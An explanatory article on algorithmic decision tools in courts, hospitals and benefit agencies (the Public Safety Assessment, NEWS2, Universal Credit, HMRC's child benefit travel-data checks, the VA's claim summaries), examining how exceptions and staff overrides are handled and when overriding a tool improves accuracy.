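# Algorithmic decision systems in hospitals, courts and public agencies, and the handling of exceptions

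## How decision tools and staff share a decision

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use software to help decide whether an arrested person goes home before trial, how soon a doctor sees a patient, and how much benefit a household gets each month. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or decides individual cases like these, using fixed rules or a statistical model. Much of this software is simple. The definition includes a points table that a nurse could add up by hand and a monthly calculation of income against a benefit rate.

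Decision software is rarely used without frontline staff, meaning the judges, clinicians, caseworkers and assessors who deal with individual cases. They enter facts, read results and usually keep some power to decide differently. The extent of that power varies widely and matters most in unusual cases.

### The main kinds of system

The simplest decision systems apply legal rules to recorded facts to calculate what a person is due. Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age, works this way. *Universal credit and automated decision making* describes how the government moved the core work of determining eligibility, assessing entitlement and calculating payment from human decision makers to automated systems. Under the same regulations, the same facts give the same amount, with no forecasting involved. The calculation is therefore fast, and the Child Poverty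 Action Group (CPAG), in *Universal credit and access to justice*, says it helped the government process nearly one million claims in a fortnight early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

A risk score is a number or category that indicates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as missing a court date. Designers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, find which recorded facts were associated with the outcome, and assign points to those facts. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail decisions in the United States, using 750,000 cases and validated it using 500,000, according to *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supports courts using the tool. A score of this kind reflects how often people with similar records had the outcome, so it cannot settle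 what a particular person will do.

Alerts and triage tools compare measurements with set thresholds, then notify staff or rank cases by urgency. They mostly determine who looks at a case next and how soon, and leave the treatment or the decision to that person.

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate prose, are a more recent addition. An office can use one to summarize a long case file or draft the findings that an official will sign. Staff correct the output by editing it, but they will not see a fact missing from the summary unless they open the file.

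### A bail hearing

At a first hearing after arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the PSA for this decision, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a trial of the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Staff in the clerk's office searched online records for the arrestee's age and eight facts about the charge and past record, such as earlier convictions and missed hearings. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, four of these nine facts add points to a score for failing to appear in court, and seven add points to a score for a new arrest. Each score runs from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest. Five of the facts determine whether a warning flag for violence appears.

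A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that the local court, public defenders and prosecutors choose together which recommendation each pair of scores produces. Two counties can therefore give the same arrestee identical scores but different recommendations.

The Dane County trial supplied the tool in half of the cases. In those cases, the judge received all this as a printout and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer how long the arrestee had lived in the area. Facts about a case that staff can observe but the system does not receive are called private information. An arrestee's steady job is an example, because the PSA has no field for it. In about three quarters of the 1,891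 cases that Imai and colleagues first analysed, the judge required only a signed promise to return.

Nearly every case involves private information. Exceptions are the narrower set of cases in which the system cannot record the relevant facts, or was not built to weigh them, so its normal output may be wrong. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey considered such a case in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), less than three months after the state's new bail law took effect. Police had arrested a twenty-year-old man for attempting to sexually assault a child. He had no adult convictions, and the PSA rated his risk of failing to appear at 1 and his risk of committing a new crime at 2. But the tool does not consider juvenile records, and his included a finding of attempted sexual assault and a later order confining him for three years. The court listed other factors the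 tool omits, including the strength of the prosecution's evidence, charges in other states, drug dependence and mental illness.

The printout was nevertheless marked "Release Not Recommended", with no explanation, but the trial judge released the man on conditions. This was an override, a staff decision that departs from the system's output. It was an odd one because the judge apparently gave weight to the low scores that accompanied the recommendation. The appellate judges sent the case back for a new decision.

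### A hospital ward

The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is a points system for spotting patients who are getting worse. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) lists six measurements for staff to record: respiration rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement scores up to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. In some hospitals, the electronic record system adds up the points and sends the alert.

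A patient who needs oxygen but whose measurements are otherwise normal scores 2. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a registered nurse must assess this patient and then decides whether to monitor more often or call for help. If the patient becomes newly confused, the score rises by 3 to 5, and the nurse no longer chooses whether to call for help. The nurse must inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and see that staff take observations at least hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should come.

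Staff still shape the result at several points. They have to judge whether a patient's confusion is new, and the College advises them to treat it as new if they cannot tell. A nurse who is worried about a low-scoring patient can call for urgent review, because concern "should always override" the score when a professional thinks it necessary to escalate care. Staff have no similar general permission to disregard a high score, although a clinical team may decide that routine scoring no longer suits a patient at the end of life.

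The designers also foresaw some exceptions. They exclude children under 16 and pregnant women, whose bodies can respond differently to acute illness, and urge caution with patients who have spinal cord injuries. They added a second oxygen scale for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and too much oxygen can do harm. A competent clinician must select this scale and note it in the record. Exceptions written into a tool this way become rules, and the nurse has to handle any that nobody foresaw.

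### A benefit claim

Employees who claim Universal Credit usually do not need to report their pay, because the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, automatically sends the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group explains in *Universal credit and employee pay* (2026) that the award depends on personal circumstances and on net pay within an "assessment period", which generally starts on the day of the claim and lasts one calendar month. The software calculates the amount payable by deducting income from the claimant's maximum award, following regulations published as *Part 3 Awards* (2023).

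A Universal Credit claimant paid on the last working day of the month may receive two salaries in one assessment period when a weekend brings payday forward. The software counts both, and that month's award shrinks or disappears. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, recounts the *Johnson* litigation over this problem. The minister argued that a change would require completely rebuilding the computer system. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and held that the failure to resolve the issue was irrational. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* page describes an automatic correction that catches most double payments among monthly earners. Staff have to intervene by hand where pay is too irregular for this correction.

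A person can otherwise change little. DWP guidance to staff, *Real Time Information*, lets them use the claimant's own information in place of the tax data only in exceptional circumstances. If earnings data does not arrive for two periods in a row, the department suspends the claim until it has the figures. A claimant who finds a mistake can dispute the award, and CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) notes that the DWP can correct an error of fact or law and fully backdate the correction. These routes cover only wrong facts or misapplied law, so a caseworker cannot use them to pay more when the formula, correctly applied, gives a harsh result.

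### From advice to a binding result

Staff may follow or ignore the output of an advisory tool, as the Dane County judge could. A default is more binding, because it stands unless a member of staff justifies a change. New Jersey law makes the same PSA a default. Under the statute in Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), a court whose order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the document authorising release. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, also sets a default for hospitals. Staff take observations at least every twelve hours unless someone senior decides otherwise for an individual patient.

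Binding tools are at the far end. Their output takes effect, and the staff who handle the case cannot change it. Universal Credit's treatment of double paydays came close to this before the correction. Australia's aged care tool is a better example because assessors had no power to override its result.

Where a tool sits on this range depends on the rules around it as well as on its code. Under New Jersey's original court rule, a recommendation against release could be sufficient evidence for detention. Hassan Travis scored 1 on both scales but still received such a recommendation because he was charged with robbery, and the judge who detained him cited it among several reasons. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court revised the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes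 that carry a life sentence. This reduced the weight of the recommendation without changing the scoring. APPR goes further and advises that the local table should guide the conditions of release but not the choice between release and detention.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Discretion is an official's or professional's authority and practical freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Someone can have the authority without the freedom to use it. A nurse exercises discretion when she decides whether to call a doctor for a patient with a score of 2.

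The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, teachers, social workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and fit general policy to each situation. He held that such work requires discretion. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) builds on his account by adding that caseworkers exercise judgement within an agency's resources, training and law, as well as alongside its software.

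To override a tool, staff need information, time and backing. At the appeal in C.W.'s case, neither the prosecutor nor the state's deputy attorney general knew whether certain charges automatically produced a recommendation against release. On a ward, staff who have the right to call for help also need someone to come. The Royal College of Physicians recalls that when it launched the score in 2012, many hospitals with earlier warning systems lacked a robust response to high scores, especially outside normal hours. It now wants response teams available at all times and free of other clinical duties. In New Jersey, judges have to explain their decision only if they depart from the recommendation. This is a sensible way to get reasons on record, but on a busy day it may also give judges a reason to follow the recommendation.

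Staff with enough time and information can still misjudge a tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it, as when a nurse keeps a visibly deteriorating patient on checks every twelve hours because the score is 0. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, as when a judge dismisses a score that has predicted missed hearings better than the judge has. Observers can seldom identify either from a single decision, because a judge who follows the score may agree with it or may not have thought about it, and one who departs from it may know something important or may just dislike numerical scores.

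### Who should decide?

People who study and run these systems disagree about who should decide when a case does not fit the tool. Some would require staff to follow the tool's result, because they expect more bad overrides than good ones. Others would leave the decision to staff, who can notice things the software does not take into account. A third group doubts that a reviewer at the end of the process can fix much, and would rather put controls on the system itself, including on whether an agency should use it.

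C.W.'s hearing is relevant to each of them. The judge did not follow the recommendation to detain him and did not explain why. His scores were low because the tool did not use his juvenile record, which only a person could bring in. The tool's designers had created that gap before the hearing, when they chose its nine inputs.

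## Why standardised systems send exceptions back to people

Every system that treats large numbers of cases alike has gaps like the one in C.W.'s scores, and they come from the same choices that make the system fast and consistent. Designers choose a fixed list of facts, the software handles the cases those facts describe well, and somebody has to deal with the rest, whether a caseworker or the person whose case it is.

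### Facts without a field

A standardised system needs the same facts about everyone, in the same form, so its designers choose a limited set of fields and the values that each can take. Staff must find and enter the fact for every extra field in every case, including the thousands in which it makes no difference. A statistical tool can use a fact only if past records contain it. Designers may be reasonable to leave out a fact that matters in one case in five hundred, but such cases will still arise, and the system will lack a fact that matters to them.

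Many forms handle cases that fit no listed category by offering a box marked "other". Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star called such boxes residual categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems such as the international list of diseases. In principle, a classification has exactly one place for everything, but Bowker and Star argued that no working classification achieves this, so its makers add headings such as "not elsewhere classified". These headings keep the case in the system but don't record what was unusual about it. Two people filed under "other" may have nothing in common except that none of the form's categories fit them, and software that reads only the form cannot tell them apart.

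A system that works with numbers often has no place to record an exception. When a claimant had two paydays in one assessment period, the Universal Credit software registered only a larger amount to deduct, so the case looked like an ordinary one of someone earning more.

Clerks used to handle many of the cases that didn't fit the procedure. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman observed accounting staff for *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983). The written procedure for paying a supplier was a fixed sequence of documents. When some were missing, staff used the others to work out what had probably happened, then completed the file so that it showed a proper payment. Suchman argued that this work produces the orderly file, so the file is poor evidence that anyone merely followed the steps. Designers who build software from the written procedure or the finished files don't see this work,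 so their software stops when a document is missing, and clerks can no longer complete the file as they once did.

### The work that remains

Automation usually starts with the cases that designers can describe fully. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 empirical studies, Putri and Syahrina (2026) note that automated systems help officials most with routine, high-volume cases that vary little. Starting with these cases is sensible, but it changes the mix of cases that reach staff.

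An office receives 10,000 cases a month. Of these, 8,000 are routine and take 10 minutes each, and 2,000 are exceptions that take 60 minutes each. Staff spend 80,000 minutes on the routine cases and 120,000 on the exceptions, an average of 20 minutes per case. When software takes over all the routine cases, staff lose 80% of their cases but only 40% of their work, and their average time per case rises to 60 minutes.

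A manager who looks only at the number of cases may conclude that the office needs 80% fewer staff. That cut would leave 40,000 minutes of staff time for 2,000 exceptions, or 20 minutes each.

| | Cases for staff | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Available per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
| Routine cases automated, staffing cut by 40% | 2,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60 |
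| Routine cases automated, staffing cut by 80% | 2,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 20 |

The last row shows the same time available per case as before automation, so a manager who watches that figure will see no change, even though staff are either rushing hour-long cases or letting a queue build up.

The software also has to distinguish routine cases from exceptions. If it mistakes 10% of the exceptions for routine cases, nobody looks at those 200 cases. The staff queue falls to 1,800 and the time available for each case rises to about 22 minutes, so the office seems to run slightly better because of the mistakes. If the software instead sends 5% of the routine cases to staff, those 400 cases take up 4,000 minutes, a tenth of the smaller workforce's time.

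In real offices, some routine cases still need a person, for example to correct a mistyped date, and an experienced caseworker may settle some exceptions in five minutes. But whenever the automated cases would have taken staff less time than average, automation removes a smaller share of the work than of the cases.

The example also assumes that staff remain as good at handling exceptions as they were before. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt this. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated normal running and expected an operator to take over when something went wrong. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for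 doing them.

Bainbridge argued that these leftover tasks also become harder. Skills fade without practice, and people develop a working knowledge of a process only by operating it and seeing the results. An operator who has watched an automated plant for years may therefore be inexperienced when a fault occurs, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs better control than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely had to step in.

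She was equally critical of the idea that operators could simply monitor the machine. Experiments had found that even motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious basis for rejecting its decisions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the training problem, noting that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for.

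Unlike control room operators, caseworkers deal with separate files and can usually leave a puzzling one until the next morning, so they lose less by not following events minute by minute. Bainbridge's argument about practice applies to them more directly. New caseworkers learn from routine cases what an ordinary payslip or medical record looks like, and those who rarely see one will probably take longer to spot an odd one. This is still a hypothesis about offices, because Bainbridge's paper is short and draws on other people's experiments, mostly with machinery.

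### Where an exception ends up

Four things can happen to an exception. The system may refer it to staff, as some designers intend for uncertain cases. Staff may reword the inputs until the system accepts them. The person concerned may have to produce proof, travel somewhere or go without money. Or the system may process the exception wrongly without anyone noticing. More than one of these can happen in a single case.

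*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of eye screening in Thailand, where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes to check for retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to specialists and could wait weeks for an answer. A Google system could grade a good photograph in minutes.

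The system's developers had set it to reject photographs that were too poor to grade. This was cautious, because a guess could miss disease. But nurses were photographing many patients quickly, often in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected were supposed to see a specialist, which could mean a trip to another hospital on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph looked healthy, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

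The system referred the cases it could not handle, as many people would want it to, but the referrals worked badly because the specialist was somewhere else. The clinic's records would count these patients as referred to a professional, although much of the burden fell on them. The study is old by the standards of medical imaging, and newer software may well accept more of the photographs, but a patient whose image it rejects would still have to travel to see the specialist.

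Staff can change an input innocently, as when they retake a blurred photograph, but a caseworker might also choose a category she knows to be wrong because the correct one produces an absurd result. Putri and Syahrina describe research in which officials adjust, ignore or work around automated recommendations to preserve their own judgement. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms. When the tools worked badly, the caseworkers did extra "repair work" to fix the resulting problems with procedures and decisions, all within their existing time limits.

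Rewording a record to fit the system is only one kind of repair work, and it is hard to count because it succeeds only when the record looks normal. It may get one family a sensible result, but it also hides how poorly the system fits the case from managers, who see a system that coped. If designers later train a new model on those records, they will be using facts that staff altered to fit the old one.

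### Child benefit and flights nobody took

A British anti-fraud exercise sent thousands of exceptions back to claimants. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and parents who move abroad usually lose it. But HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. In 2024, HMRC began testing whether it could use travel data to identify parents who had left the country without reporting it.

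The method compared claimants with passenger details held by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to find people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined the exercise in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Airlines and other operators collect the passenger details before travel, so the data include people who cancelled or missed their trip. The United Kingdom does not currently collect border control data when people leave. The first two stages of the exercise also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border could appear never to have returned.

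The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. An earlier article, The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, describes a woman who missed a flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In both cases it mattered that the travellers had not boarded the plane, but the travel data had no reliable way to record this.

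HMRC knew about these limits. During the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff checked records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system that deducts tax from wages, for signs that a flagged person had continued to work in Britain. They removed 527 of 4,183 matches before anyone received a letter. HMRC then opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks.

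When the full exercise began in August 2025, the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use to sort the exceptions were not yet available, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, since it meant interpreting gaps in pay, pensions and possible foreign employers. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry but still suspended payments at the beginning. Operational and policy staff had agreed to this at a workshop, without formally assessing the risks.

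Two other changes made matters worse. The search period grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a form with 73 questions. Claimants had a month to gather evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from their doctor.

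By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The cases came back by phone to its staff, who handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, trained the new staff to do a simpler PAYE check and used that check to restore 5,327 payments. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

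In September, HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament's Treasury Committee updated results (Marks, 2026). By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people it had contacted were eligible.

The totals could be wrong in either direction. The National Audit Office thinks phone confirmation probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,400 may not qualify. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been entitled families that never managed to complete the form. The Detail reported that claimants in the pilot later overturned around 14% of the decisions against them.

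Early counts were even less reliable. In January, Marks told the committee that HMRC had wrongly suspended at least 71% of the claims, a figure he later cut to around 60%. The order in which HMRC closed cases may explain part of the difference. At the end of December, it had found about 12,800 people eligible and only 1,000 ineligible, because it had not yet finished most of the enquiries that would go against claimants.

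HMRC says it used no automated decision-making. After a data match, a member of staff suspended each payment by hand, and staff considered the evidence before a final decision. But without the PAYE check, the person suspending the payment had little that could reveal a cancelled flight. The woman with sepsis had the missing fact, but she didn't learn that HMRC needed it until her payments stopped.

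HMRC had accepted beforehand that it would catch some eligible families and expected them to face a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. Neither figure includes the hours eligible parents spent finding bank statements and waiting on the phone.

### Summaries of veterans' medical records

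Unlike a parent whose money stops, a person who receives an ordinary refusal letter may not know at once that something has gone wrong. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation for injuries and illnesses connected to military service. Since December 2021, it has used a tool called Automated Decision Support to prepare some of these claims. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, investigated the tool in an article published by KSL.

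The tool gathers a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence in the file, it orders a medical examination. A human rater refers to the summary when deciding how severe the condition is, whether it comes from military service and how much to pay. The tool therefore affects what the rater is likely to read before making the decision.

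An exception here might be a veteran whose important evidence is in an unusual place or in words the search misses. The summary would still look complete, so a rater who relied on it would have no reason to open the full record. In 2025, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the treatment records of a veteran whose asthma claim the VA had refused without an asthma examination. In a 2024 case about hearing loss, a review found that an automated system had missed relevant evidence. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details.

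These cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often. The national figures are harder to interpret. The VA counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. Throughout these years, the VA extended the tool to more conditions and offices.

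The two trends coincide, but one may not have caused the other. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the higher count to a fourfold increase in these reviews between 2020 and 2026, which could account for most of the fivefold increase in errors. That growth alone does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share. The cause might be a change in the kinds of case that veterans appealed, or mistakes by human staff, which the published statistics do not separate from automated ones. Comparing similar claims prepared with and without the tool in the same months would be much more informative than the national totals.

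The VA also points to its accuracy score, which was close to 94% in April 2026, the highest in two years. The score can be correct even as review results worsen, because it comes from a sample of approvals and denials, while the reviews cover only decisions that veterans contested.

Neither measure would necessarily reveal unnoticed exceptions. The VA tracks these evidence-gathering errors only when a veteran appeals, and many never do. An error in a claim that is never appealed is like one of the 200 misclassified cases in the invented office, where the number of cases nobody looked at is known only because the example supplied it.

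### When standardisation leaves fewer exceptions

Designers can reduce the number of difficult cases by recording the missing fact or by changing the rule so that the fact no longer matters. Standardisation therefore does not always produce a growing number of them.

HMRC has tried the first approach. When it restarted its enquiries in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, and removed cases where the child was born after the parent's absence. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and the initial form has 15 questions. Marks reports that almost half of the claimants in the cases closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The enquiries therefore seem to be catching fewer eligible families for each ineligible one.

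The PAYE check may account for nearly all of this improvement. Without the 5,327 people the check eventually cleared, the first rollout would also have had an ineligible rate of about 49%. It is too early to expect the benefit of the other changes to appear in the figures, and it has not yet done so. HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries, and the rate in the first rollout rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

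Better data also help some people more than others. The PAYE check can clear employees with a steady British wage, but people who are self-employed or living on benefits still have to prove where they live. According to The Detail, these people make up most of the cases.

This pattern is likely to be common, because new data settle the easier exceptions first. Suppose the invented office finds a data source that resolves 1,000 of its 2,000 exceptions, each of which would have taken 40 minutes. The number of exceptions halves, but the work falls by only a third, because the remaining cases take 80 minutes on average. The office benefits, as do the 1,000 people who no longer wait, but a manager who halved the staff in response would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale.

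Simpler rules can remove exceptions. Child Benefit does not depend on a monthly calculation of wages, so it has no double paydays to correct. Its problem arose from the residence condition, which depends on facts HMRC does not hold. Dropping that condition would end the problem, but it would also mean paying families who have moved abroad. HMRC considered asking every family to reconfirm its residence from time to time, but this would spread the burden across millions of people who had done nothing to raise suspicion.

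HMRC chose a narrower simplification for Northern Ireland. It stopped investigating residents whose recorded trip was to Ireland, because so many return by land. This spares a group whose data were especially poor, but allows some ineligible claims to continue. HMRC at first also excluded Northern Irish travellers to other destinations. It corrected this in April 2026 by bringing them back in, after finding that their rate of incorrect claims was comparable with the rest of the country.

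Some kinds of decision need less human correction after they are automated. Putri and Syahrina find stronger automation in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised, and more continuing human involvement in welfare and the courts, where context matters more. They argue that the structure of the decision before automation explains the difference. This is consistent with standardised systems sending exceptions back to people, but the ranking rests on few studies, including four on employment services and only one on the courts.

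Alongside the child welfare tools that created extra work, Saxena and Guha describe a simple one built around caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma. They report that it led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. The invented office could find time for something similar, because automating its routine cases frees 80,000 minutes a month, but the manager who cuts staffing by 80% takes away 160,000.

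## The case for holding staff to the tool's result

Even when staff have enough time to consider exceptions, they may decide them worse than the software would. Staff who override a tool correct some of its mistakes but also make new ones. Much of the evidence that they make more mistakes than they correct comes from a dispute in psychology that began long before most of the software existed.

### Judgement and formula

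In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a view. In statistical prediction, a formula or table produces the forecast, so any two clerks who apply it correctly get the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the methods, and the formula did at least as well in every one.

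In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe a comparison from 1943. College counsellors read new students' test scores, personality results and an eight-page form, interviewed the students, and then predicted their grades. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

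Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl again favoured the formula in a 1989 review. William Grove and colleagues then analysed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 and the clinician in eight. The other 64 counted as ties, a category broad enough to include a formula that was right 59% of the time against a clinician who was right 50% of the time. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

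These studies mostly compared a person with a formula, which is different from letting a person see the formula's answer and reject it. Grove and Meehl used arithmetic to apply the results to that second situation. When a question has two possible answers, a clinician and a formula that agree are either both right or both wrong. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the cases where they disagree, and if the formula is more accurate overall, the clinician is wrong in most of those cases. This argument applies to the 64 studies that favoured the formula. In the ties, neither was clearly more accurate, and Grove and Meehl would choose the formula because it usually costs less.

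In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer an explanation for why a formula can do better than people who have more facts. People's judgements vary when they ought to be the same, and they call this unwanted variation noise. Two judges may treat the same arrestee differently, and one judge may decide differently on Monday and Friday. These errors do not cancel out, because a court that needlessly detains one person and rashly releases another has made two mistakes, even though its average looks right. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, and this consistency helps a lot even when the formula is crude. Grove and Meehl point to research in which formulas did remarkably well with equal or even randomly scrambled weights.

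### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for an override. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then a researcher learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Keeping the forecast would be absurd. Each such fact is rare, but designers cannot dismiss them, because there may be many different ones that together affect a sizeable group.

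Meehl nevertheless thought that people too often believe they have found an exception like the broken leg. Anyone can check whether a man is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that a cast makes it hard to get about. A parole board that disregards a high risk score because a prisoner seems remorseful has weaker grounds for an exception, because remorse is hard to observe reliably and its link with later behaviour is uncertain. People also remember the formula's mistakes that they would have caught, but forget the correct forecasts that they would have wrongly overruled.

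Some exceptions pass this test easily. Bank records prove that a Universal Credit claimant had two paydays in one assessment period, and the effect on the award is easy to calculate. A hospital can confirm that a woman was in intensive care when her flight left. C.W.'s juvenile record is harder to classify. The court could verify it, but it showed only that a new offence was more likely, so it was closer to ordinary evidence than to a plaster cast.

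Grove and Meehl acknowledged a weakness in their argument. Many disagreements with a formula may arise because clinicians weigh ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, not because they know special facts. Overrides based on special facts could be right more often than not, yet be too few to show in the totals. In that case, telling clinicians to stop making them would reduce accuracy. Grove and Meehl tentatively suggested allowing such overrides but setting a high threshold for them, and they knew of no study that had tested the question. A version of the view could therefore let staff depart from the tool's result when they can prove a fact whose effect is nearly certain, and hold them to the result otherwise.

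They were less sympathetic to the complaint that statistics describe groups, whereas professionals deal with individuals. A patient considering an operation wants to know how often it works, and would not be satisfied if the surgeon replied that every patient is unique. But they conceded that each person belongs to many groups, with different rates of the outcome being predicted. Meehl, then 75, had a damaged heart valve and walked five miles a day, so an actuary's estimate of his chance of dying within a year would depend on which of these facts the actuary used.

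### When an override helps

The number of good overrides cannot settle the matter, because even a careless reviewer will catch some mistakes. Suppose that every case has a right answer and a wrong one, and that all mistakes cost the same. The tool is wrong in a share p of cases. Staff reverse a share d of its wrong outputs, which corrects p × d of all cases. They also reverse a share f of its right outputs, which spoils (1 − p) × f of all cases. The net gain is therefore:

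p × d − (1 − p) × f

If a tool is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, staff who catch half of its mistakes correct 50 cases. If they also reverse 5% of the 900 right outputs, they introduce 45 errors, for a net gain of five correct decisions, or 0.5 percentage points. If they reverse 10% of the right outputs, they introduce 90 errors, for a net loss of 40 correct decisions, or 4 points. Staff catch the same 50 mistakes in both scenarios, so a manager who collects stories of successful overrides could not tell the two apart.

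Overrides reduce total errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the tool's error rate, d is the chance that staff reverse a wrong output, and f is the chance that they reverse a right one. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, staff must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. The required ratio rises as the tool becomes more accurate.

| Share of the tool's outputs that are wrong | How many times likelier staff must be to reverse a wrong output than a right one | Right outputs that staff can reverse before losses exceed gains, if they catch half the mistakes |
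|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 21.4% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |

An office that buys a better tool may need to restrict overrides that used to be worthwhile, even though its staff are as perceptive as before.

The result can reverse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If each correction is worth B and each new mistake does harm H, the gain becomes p × d × B − (1 − p) × f × H. Imagine 1,000 patients with low warning scores, 100 of whom are getting worse. Nurses call a doctor for 50 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 who are fine. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is the losing example above. But if missing a deteriorating patient does 20 times as much harm as a needless call, the nurses prevent 1,000 units of harm and cause 90.

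Suppose 100 of 1,000 high scores are false alarms. If nurses dismiss 50 of the false alarms and 45 of the real ones, they save 50 units and lose 900. Numbers like these would justify giving nurses more freedom to override low scores than high ones, as NEWS2 does.

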